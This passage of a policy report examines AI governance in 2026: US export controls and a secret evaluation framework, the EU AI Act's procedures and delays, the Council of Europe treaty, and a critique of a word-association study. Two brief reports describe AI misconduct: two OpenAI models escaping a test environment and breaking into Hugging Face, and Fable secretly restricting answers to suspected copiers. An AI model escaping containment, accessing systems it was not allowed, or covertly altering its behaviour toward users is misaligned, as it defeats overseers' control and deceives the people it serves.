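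The legal basis was unusual. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a rule on military intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to all foreigners, including those from allied countries.

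The harder legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export at all. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or source code. The department's best reply is that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The *Review*'s essay considers this reply weak, because the export rules do not treat a finished program as a release of its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the code from the program. A company called Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June.

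Commerce relaxed the ban before any court had settled the point. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it let a small group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic had added safeguards against a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

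### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

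OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes stricter control, with officials having to approve each customer and around 20 customers at launch. The difference is important because the government would have more power if it could reject customers than if it only received a list of them. OpenAI objected to the process as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and developers. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

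### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to turn the June order into a working framework, and they met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The next day White House staff took invited companies through the text. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, so it does little to stop foreign attackers from getting hacking tools from them.

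Trump's order did not require this degree of secrecy. It classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

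The government answered on 30 October with an index of 30 records, all of which it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the entries. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". They date from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework, starting on the day news broke of their request to OpenAI.

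### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the United States now licenses advanced AI models in practice. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he reasons that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public may have it. In his view, these measures together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

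Conner's argument depends on the link between the two June cases. He thinks that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to everyone else, and that OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request two weeks later because it had seen what might happen if it refused. He has no statement from OpenAI to prove this, though the timing makes it plausible. He also fears that, under secret rules, an administration could give early access to one political party's national committee and not to the other's, or hold back a model while a favoured competitor released its own.

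Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but some on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The administration says it protects security without regulating AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. Officials treated the Anthropic case as a separate matter of export control. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, his statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to his department's review of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology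 will reach the wrong users. In the administration's account, OpenAI simply accepted a request.

The administration has a point about the law, since a developer that declines to join the framework breaks no rule in the order. Just Security, a legal publication, adds that officials could not lawfully have created a permit system without Congress or an existing statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Conner has the better case about practice, at least for June and July. The letter to Anthropic literally imposed a licence requirement, and the index of withheld records shows that officials were still clearing early users well into September. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have refused any of these users, and if they approve every name a company sends, "licensing" is too strong a word.

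The voluntary framework also lacks the protections of drug or aviation licensing, where applicants can read the criteria and challenge a refusal. AI companies in the framework have nothing to appeal against, and Trump's order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that, without set rules, observers could not tell whether the June ban came from concern for safety or hostility to Anthropic, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February.

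### Exports and global governance

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI and to adopt American rules with it. Executive Order 14320, of July 2025, set up an export programme for complete packages of AI technology. According to the excerpt in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), the aim is to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, to strengthen alliances and secure continued "technological dominance".

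Standards are the part of this most closely related to safety. American technical standards come mainly from industry, while NIST convenes and advises. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents that relies on companies to lead the drafting and on American participation in international standards bodies. China's effort is led by the state, whereas American influence depends mostly on what companies such as OpenAI and Google already do, because foreign customers who buy their products usually get their safety practices too.

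The Trump administration objects to international bodies that would have authority over AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That month, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointment of the UN's Scientific Panel, but it endorsed the voluntary declaration from New Delhi. The administration evidently objects to institutions that might one day constrain American companies, but not to every joint declaration.

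The United States prefers to work with selected governments. Technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025 provide for cooperation between CAISI and those countries' AI institutes, and the September 2026 dialogue with China is also bilateral. Small groups can act faster, but they also leave Washington free to choose its partners and change the terms.

The June ban damaged this policy. Export promotion relies on allies' willingness to depend on American AI, and the letter to Anthropic, which made no exception for allies, showed that an American official could cut them off without notice. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described decisions about access to frontier models as moving quietly out of open politics. Ferren's *The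 U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* adds that Anthropic had also behaved badly. The day before the ban, the company had apologised because Fable was secretly restricting the answers it gave to users suspected of trying to copy the technology.

### What a partner government can rely on

The United States has several AI policy instruments for a foreign ministry to consider in its planning, but few of them bind companies or have a public text.

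| Instrument | Whom it binds | What outsiders can read | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | The full text | A president can revoke it |
| Voluntary framework | Nobody, under the order | Its title, date and length | Officials can rewrite it in private |
| Export controls on a named model | The developer | Only what leaks or what officials announce | Commerce can impose or lift them by letter |
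| CAISI's tests | Developers that agree to them | Older reports | Either side can withdraw |
| NIST's Risk Management Framework | Nobody | The full text | NIST can revise it |

Export control is the strongest US power and also the hardest to predict. The Commerce Department can stop a model's export within hours, and its letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. The NIST framework is open and easy to adopt, but it doesn't give partners information about particular models, which CAISI's reports used to provide. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies receive details of the new framework, so allies outside the process have to guess what it contains.

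An ally can do some of the checking itself. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, under its own relationship with Anthropic. For a government with skilled testers, this is probably the best source of evidence because it does not depend on what Washington publishes. But the testers still need Washington's permission. The June ban, as written, made no exception for foreign testers, and Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments has no public answer.

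American legislation would be a firmer basis, since a president cannot revoke a statute. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which foreign governments can then read, and to report serious incidents. The White House's March proposal to override state AI laws could end these requirements. In Congress, supporters of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act want a federal oversight framework under civilian control. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, arguing that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

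## The European Union and the Council of Europe: product rules and rights

The European Union treats AI safety mainly as a matter of product law. A company that wants to sell a lift or a toy in the EU must first meet safety requirements, and the AI Act of 2024 extends this approach to software. The Act protects health and safety, as older product laws do, but also fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. A hiring program that never malfunctions can therefore still fail the EU's requirements if it ranks women below equally qualified men.

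The EU's AI Act binds companies directly in all 27 member states. According to the law firm Cooley, it also applies to companies elsewhere if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. The Act bans a few practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions at work, and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" uses. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

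### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads applications and ranks the candidates. The law already sets out the following steps, but none will be compulsory until December 2027.

The company first classifies its product. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit and policing. Providers can claim an exemption for a tool that performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so providers cannot claim it for a ranking program. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to let providers that claim the exemption stay out of the EU's register of AI systems, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission has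 also drafted guidelines on classification.

The provider must then run a risk management process for as long as the software is in use. Its staff identify risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and test the result against measures they chose in advance. The main danger here is discrimination. If past managers mostly hired men, a model that learns from their decisions may be biased towards men too. Removing the applicants' sex from the data may not help, because career breaks and hobbies can indicate it.

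The provider may need data on ethnicity or health to find such a bias, but EU law normally protects that data from this kind of use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and allows this use under strict conditions. The provider may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

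Before the first sale, the provider writes technical documentation that explains how the software works, where its data came from, how it performed in tests and how a person can overrule it. The provider keeps this file for ten years so that an inspector can later find out what the company knew.

The next step is conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Providers of recruitment software do this check themselves. Independent examiners, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. Providers can simplify the assessment by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product built to these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

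The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also found on toys and chargers, and enters the software in the EU's register. For this kind of product, the marking records the provider's own judgement, which no outside examiner has to confirm.

National market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale. They can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a product off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights law, normally within 15 days. Employers who use the software must tell applicants, and a rejected applicant can ask what part it played in the decision.

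The system has two weak points. The first is that product testing suits physical hazards better than rights. Engineers can agree on when a lift cable is too weak, and a standards body can specify how to measure the gap between men's and women's scores. But how large a gap the law tolerates depends on the job and the employer's reasons, which a court has to weigh. The second is staffing and organisation in the member states. They had to set up contact points by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about theirs, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Yicai journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'").

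### A frontier model

The rules for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do, regardless of how buyers use it. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Engineers usually estimate that number by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. One with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

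Computing power is a useful test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, and a small model can acquire many of a large one's skills through distillation. To allow for this, the Act lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

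The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These duties generally do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal work. China's rules on generative AI have the same gap.

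The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework that states how much risk they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches that level. They examine four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. They bring in outside evaluators in most cases and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

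OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Signing does not prove compliance, because the European Union's legislators wrote in the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A more basic limitation is that each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, so two signatories can reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the Code.

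The AI Office could do little about violations until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. It can now demand documents and access to a model, test the model, and order a company to reduce a risk. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026), the Office can also restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. A developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model. If the Office acts later, the developer can read the criteria in a published law and challenge a fine in court, neither of which is possible under Washington's unpublished framework.

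It is less certain that the Office can use these powers well. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but without penalties.

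The Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on others' models and from whistleblowers. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Omnibus, the Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Legislators asked the Commission to give the Office adequate money and permanent technical staff but set no figure.

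### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. By then the standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Omnibus moved several dates and added a new ban.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 |
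| AI Office's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market; unchanged for new ones |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
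| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a frontier developer must meet all its duties for any new model, and the AI Office can punish it if it does not. A shop whose cameras read customers' emotions must put up a notice. The company with the ranking program does not have any of the high-risk duties yet, but the EU's older laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to it.

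If that company lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change. This gives companies a reason to launch early and update cautiously. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Cooley lists that date among the changes, but it was already in the original Act.

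The legislators maintain that the Omnibus does not lower the level of protection. That may be true of the final rules, but people who apply for a job in 2027 will have less protection than the original Act would have given them. The new law is clearly stricter in one respect, its ban on sexual images. The ban covers apps made for creating them, as well as general-purpose image generators if users can foreseeably produce such images and the provider has no adequate safeguards. It also applies to products already on sale.

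The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws, and the change leaves them with one of these, the law on machines. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law, to apply by August 2028.

### The agenda abroad

The EU has always meant the Act to have influence outside its borders. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". In June 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published an International Digital Strategy, which adds a commercial aim to that of shaping international rules and standards. It proposes more digital partnerships with other governments and a "tech business offer" of European investment and technology. The offer resembles the American export programme, but the EU has fewer leading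 AI companies whose products could spread its rules abroad.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, promised in a speech to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. It also takes part in joint tests with other countries' AI institutes.

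Foreign tests have no automatic standing in EU law. EU data protection law lets companies send personal data freely to any country whose privacy rules the Commission has declared adequate, but the AI Act has no similar procedure for model evaluations. For high-risk products, a foreign examiner can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the examiner meets equivalent requirements. A frontier developer can include results from the British or American institute in its report to the AI Office, which decides how much weight to give them. Because the American institute, CAISI, has stopped publishing its evaluations of advanced models, the Office probably has to rely on developers for the American results.

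The EU's main hope for influence abroad is that foreign companies will follow its rules everywhere because they want to sell in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It depends partly on whether a company can cheaply make a separate version for Europe. A frontier developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so an evaluation it does for the AI Office also covers the model that customers in Brazil or India use. A maker of recruitment software can more easily sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere. The effect should therefore be stronger for the frontier rules than for the high-risk ones.

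Some of the evidence fits this. Most leading American developers signed the Code of Practice. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a second code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI has also extended its watermarks to audio. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk one.

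These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the companies might have done much the same anyway. Frontier developers tested their models for dangerous abilities before the Act applied, and China made labels on AI-generated content compulsory eleven months before the EU did. California chose a threshold of 10^26 operations for its 2025 law, ten times the EU's. Companies can also keep products out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld models that handle both images and text from users based there, blaming unpredictable regulation. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules, so foreign companies can hardly copy them yet. Access to the European market does seem to have led frontier developers to put their safety practices in writing and report on them to a regulator, but there is little sign yet that it has changed how companies elsewhere build ordinary AI products.

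### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU. It has 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2024 it adopted a treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part in the negotiations.

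The treaty binds governments, which must then decide what to require of others. Its object is to make activities throughout an AI system's life "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). It creates no new human rights. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that the aim is to apply existing obligations to AI.

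The treaty then sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some bind governments more strongly than others. Governments "shall adopt or maintain" measures on the first five. Reliability is the closest of the seven to an engineer's idea of safety, but governments need only take measures on it "as appropriate". On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on them to allow supervised testing.

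Each country must also have a way to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to rights and democracy. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives a benefit. Officials would consider how likely and how serious an error would be, document the risks and keep monitoring them. "Where appropriate", they would also consult the people affected and test the system before first use. A claimant would need enough information to contest a decision and somewhere to complain. Governments must also consider whether to ban certain uses, but the treaty does not name any. In November 2024, the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing these risks.

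National security is one of two areas where governments have most freedom. A country need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. To keep the national security exemption narrow, the Council of Europe includes ordinary police work in the treaty unless national security is at stake, and includes systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. But no international body rules on whether a government has used the exemption honestly, and a border surveillance system could plausibly fall inside or outside it.

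The other area is private companies. A government must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the explanatory report. Each country must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The choice presumably made signing easier for countries that prefer voluntary rules, such as the United States. It also means a company can have legal duties in one country and none in another, even though both countries comply with the treaty.

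Countries mostly enforce the treaty themselves. Each country must have an independent oversight body with adequate powers, and must report on its work to a conference of the parties within two years. The treaty has no court of its own, and governments settle disputes by negotiation.

The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its file *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law who discusses the treaty as a Western alternative to WAICO, wrote in August 2026 that fewer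 than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. He was right about states but did not mention the EU's ratification.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed individually, because the EU joined on behalf of them all. The missing ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

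Eunews reported that when the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global". The treaty adds little to the Act for companies in Europe, because the EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the Act. The Act's rules on hiring, credit and education do not start until December 2027. The treaty could matter more in countries such as Albania or Moldova, which have signed it and are not bound by the Act, but only once they ratify it.

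## Whether the three use safety to mean the same thing

The EU, the United States and China have different priorities when they regulate AI in the name of safety. It is harder to say whether they disagree about one subject or are dealing with separate subjects that share a name. Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts from 2023 to 2025 and concluded, in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, that the three use the same words while governing "fundamentally different things". If Guo and Zhang are right, joint work on AI safety could fail even among governments that want it to succeed.

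### How Guo and Zhang compared the texts

The collection includes the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A computer program split each text into tokens, the units it would count, and treated fixed phrases such as "high risk" as one token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program used a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to divide the Chinese text. It then moved a window of 15 tokens through each text and recorded which words appeared in it together.

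Common words often appear together by chance. To allow for this, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words share a window with how often they would if they were scattered at random:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 1 means the words only appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance. Suppose "safety" is in 10 percent of windows, "health" is in 5 percent, and both are in 2 percent. By chance, both would appear in 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, of windows, so they appear together four times as often as expected. The score is ln 4 / (−ln 0.02) ≈ 1.39 / 3.91, or about 0.35.

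The researchers then drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking associated words. They removed weak links, except for some to very common words such as "AI" and "safety". Two measures describe a word's place in the network. Degree centrality is the share of the other words to which it is linked. Eigenvector centrality also counts links, but gives more weight to links with well-connected words. Guo and Zhang take a high degree centrality as a sign of what a government sees as the problem, and a high eigenvector centrality as a sign of how it acts.

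| Measure | EU texts | US texts | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health 0.517; security 0.319 | robustness 0.383; reliability 0.342 | stability 0.242; evaluation/testing 0.226; rights/interests 0.225 |
| Highest degree centrality | high risk 0.367; AI system 0.327 | risk 0.388; AI and right, both 0.367 | *anquan* 0.286; AI 0.245 |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment 0.455; notified body and quality management, both 0.451 | education 0.437; employment and finance, both 0.401 | generation/synthesis 0.484; labelling 0.460; content 0.421 |

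In Guo and Zhang's interpretation, the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not unsettle society. They call the result "structural incommensurability". Officials can understand each other's documents, but the word "safety" triggers a different procedure in each place, and no rule converts the outcome of one into the terms of another. Guo and Zhang therefore doubt that technical adjustments can align the three systems, and they recommend ways of translating between them over universal standards.

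### What the numbers support

The European result is well supported. Of the 975 windows that contain "health", 715 also contain "safety". The AI Act repeatedly names health and safety together as things it protects.

The American result is much weaker. Because the window moves one token at a time, a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" are each in exactly 15 windows, so each apparently occurs once in the American texts. The finding that Americans see safety as an engineering property is therefore based on one or two passages.

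In the Chinese texts, "stability" scores only slightly higher than "testing" and "rights" for association with *anquan*. It shares 128 of its 135 windows with *anquan*, whereas "rights" shares all 75 of its windows but scores lower because it is rarer. A word much rarer than *anquan* cannot score 1 even if it always appears with *anquan*, and its maximum score falls as it gets rarer. The published counts imply a maximum of about 0.26 for "stability" and 0.225 for "rights", which "rights" reaches. The Chinese term for "rights" here, *quanyi* (权益), means rights and interests, so its score is not evidence of concern for civil liberties. But in these data, *anquan* is about as closely associated with testing and people's interests as with stability.

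The degree scores also look more precise than they are. They are all multiples of 1/49, which means each network has 50 words and a difference of 0.02 is a single link. "Risk" leads the American network by one link. "Safety" has 14 links in both the European and American networks, and *anquan* has 14 in the Chinese one. *Anquan* ranks first in its network only because the other Chinese words have fewer links.

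Guo and Zhang nevertheless call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical terms to political ones. Their appendix measures this by betweenness centrality, which is based on how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, almost the same as "safety" in the American texts (0.050) and less than "safety" in the European ones (0.093). In the Chinese network, "R&D" and "algorithm" both score above 0.28.

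Terms in tight clusters get higher eigenvector scores, so a list that one document repeats can dominate the ranking. "Finance" is near the top of the American ranking but occurs only six times. The leading Chinese terms, including the verb "add", are the vocabulary of China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, so one regulation may account for much of that result.

The program may also have prepared the texts inconsistently. Judging by the counts, the American texts came to only about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 6,200 for the Chinese and 7,400 for the European ones. The terms in the appendix make up nearly all of the American tokens but only about a third of the Chinese ones. The program seems to have dropped most ordinary words from the English texts but kept many in the Chinese. If so, 15 tokens cover a longer stretch of English than of Chinese, and scores from the two languages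 are not directly comparable.

### Whether the governments govern different objects

The results depend on the choice of texts as much as on the arithmetic. The American texts include the revoked Order 14110, so the American network partly reflects a policy that has ended. "Right" has 18 links in that network and 15 in the European one, and "privacy" and "discrimination" are also well connected in the American network. Few people would describe Washington's current policy, which includes a classified threshold for hacking ability, as more concerned with rights than the EU's.

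Each government's safety rules also cover more than one object. In the European network, "systemic risk" has 12 links and a higher betweenness score than "high risk". This reflects the AI Act's separate rules for the most capable models, which differ from a system where the maker certifies a product once and then sells it. China likewise has separate rules for chatbot answers, AI companions and research ethics, so its approach to one could resemble Europe's or America's even if its approach to the others did not.

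The largest gap in the argument is that it draws conclusions about cooperation from the words officials use. Co-occurrence shows which ideas officials mention together, but showing that two governments are unable to work together would take evidence from actual attempts. Washington and Beijing, for example, agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting incidents without agreeing on what to call the technology. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that enforcement may differ from what the texts prescribe and that their data cover a short period. Their argument is stronger on procedure, since a Chinese registration does not count as a European conformity assessment even when both are called "safety".

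The word *anquan* complicates the comparison because it means both "safety" and "security", but Guo and Zhang compare it only with "safety". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, which examines how this affects engineers, Zhao (2026) points out that China's national standards for functional safety, which aim to keep a malfunctioning machine from hurting people, correspond to an international series that European engineers also use. Chinese engineers call this *anquan* and mean the same thing by it as European engineers mean by "functional safety".

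But because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, it can still cause mistakes. In one of Zhao's examples, a company argues that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard the company has identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and alters how the car perceives the road. If the review papers describe this only as an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may go back to the list of hazards and never ask how the company keeps attackers out. Zhao proposes that technical writers use *anquan* for safety and *anbao* (安保) for security, without renaming existing laws and standards. The proposal is a small example of the translation that Guo and Zhang recommend.

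### Comparing risks instead of words

Researchers who compare lists of risks find more common ground than those who compare vocabulary. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts government rules and company policies into 314 specific risks, grouped under broader categories. The EU, the United States and China all addressed automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in heavily regulated fields, misrepresentation, privacy and discrimination. Both this paper and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of model tests built on the same scheme, put the number of shared categories at seven, but each lists more than seven. The six subjects named here appear in both lists.

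The three governments sometimes share specific concerns. On automated decisions, all three mentioned biased algorithms, a lack of human oversight and the possibility of error. Only China listed the disruption of social order, only the EU listed the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, and only the United States listed harm to workers. The American entry came from Order 14110, so it too has lapsed.

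The three can recognise the same category of risk but impose different legal duties. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, EU law and its explanatory passages covered 23 categories, but the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. Still, *AIR-Bench* is evidence against the view that the three meanings are incompatible. It combines all three sets of rules in one test, so at least some of these risks have a common measure, although regulators may not accept the results.

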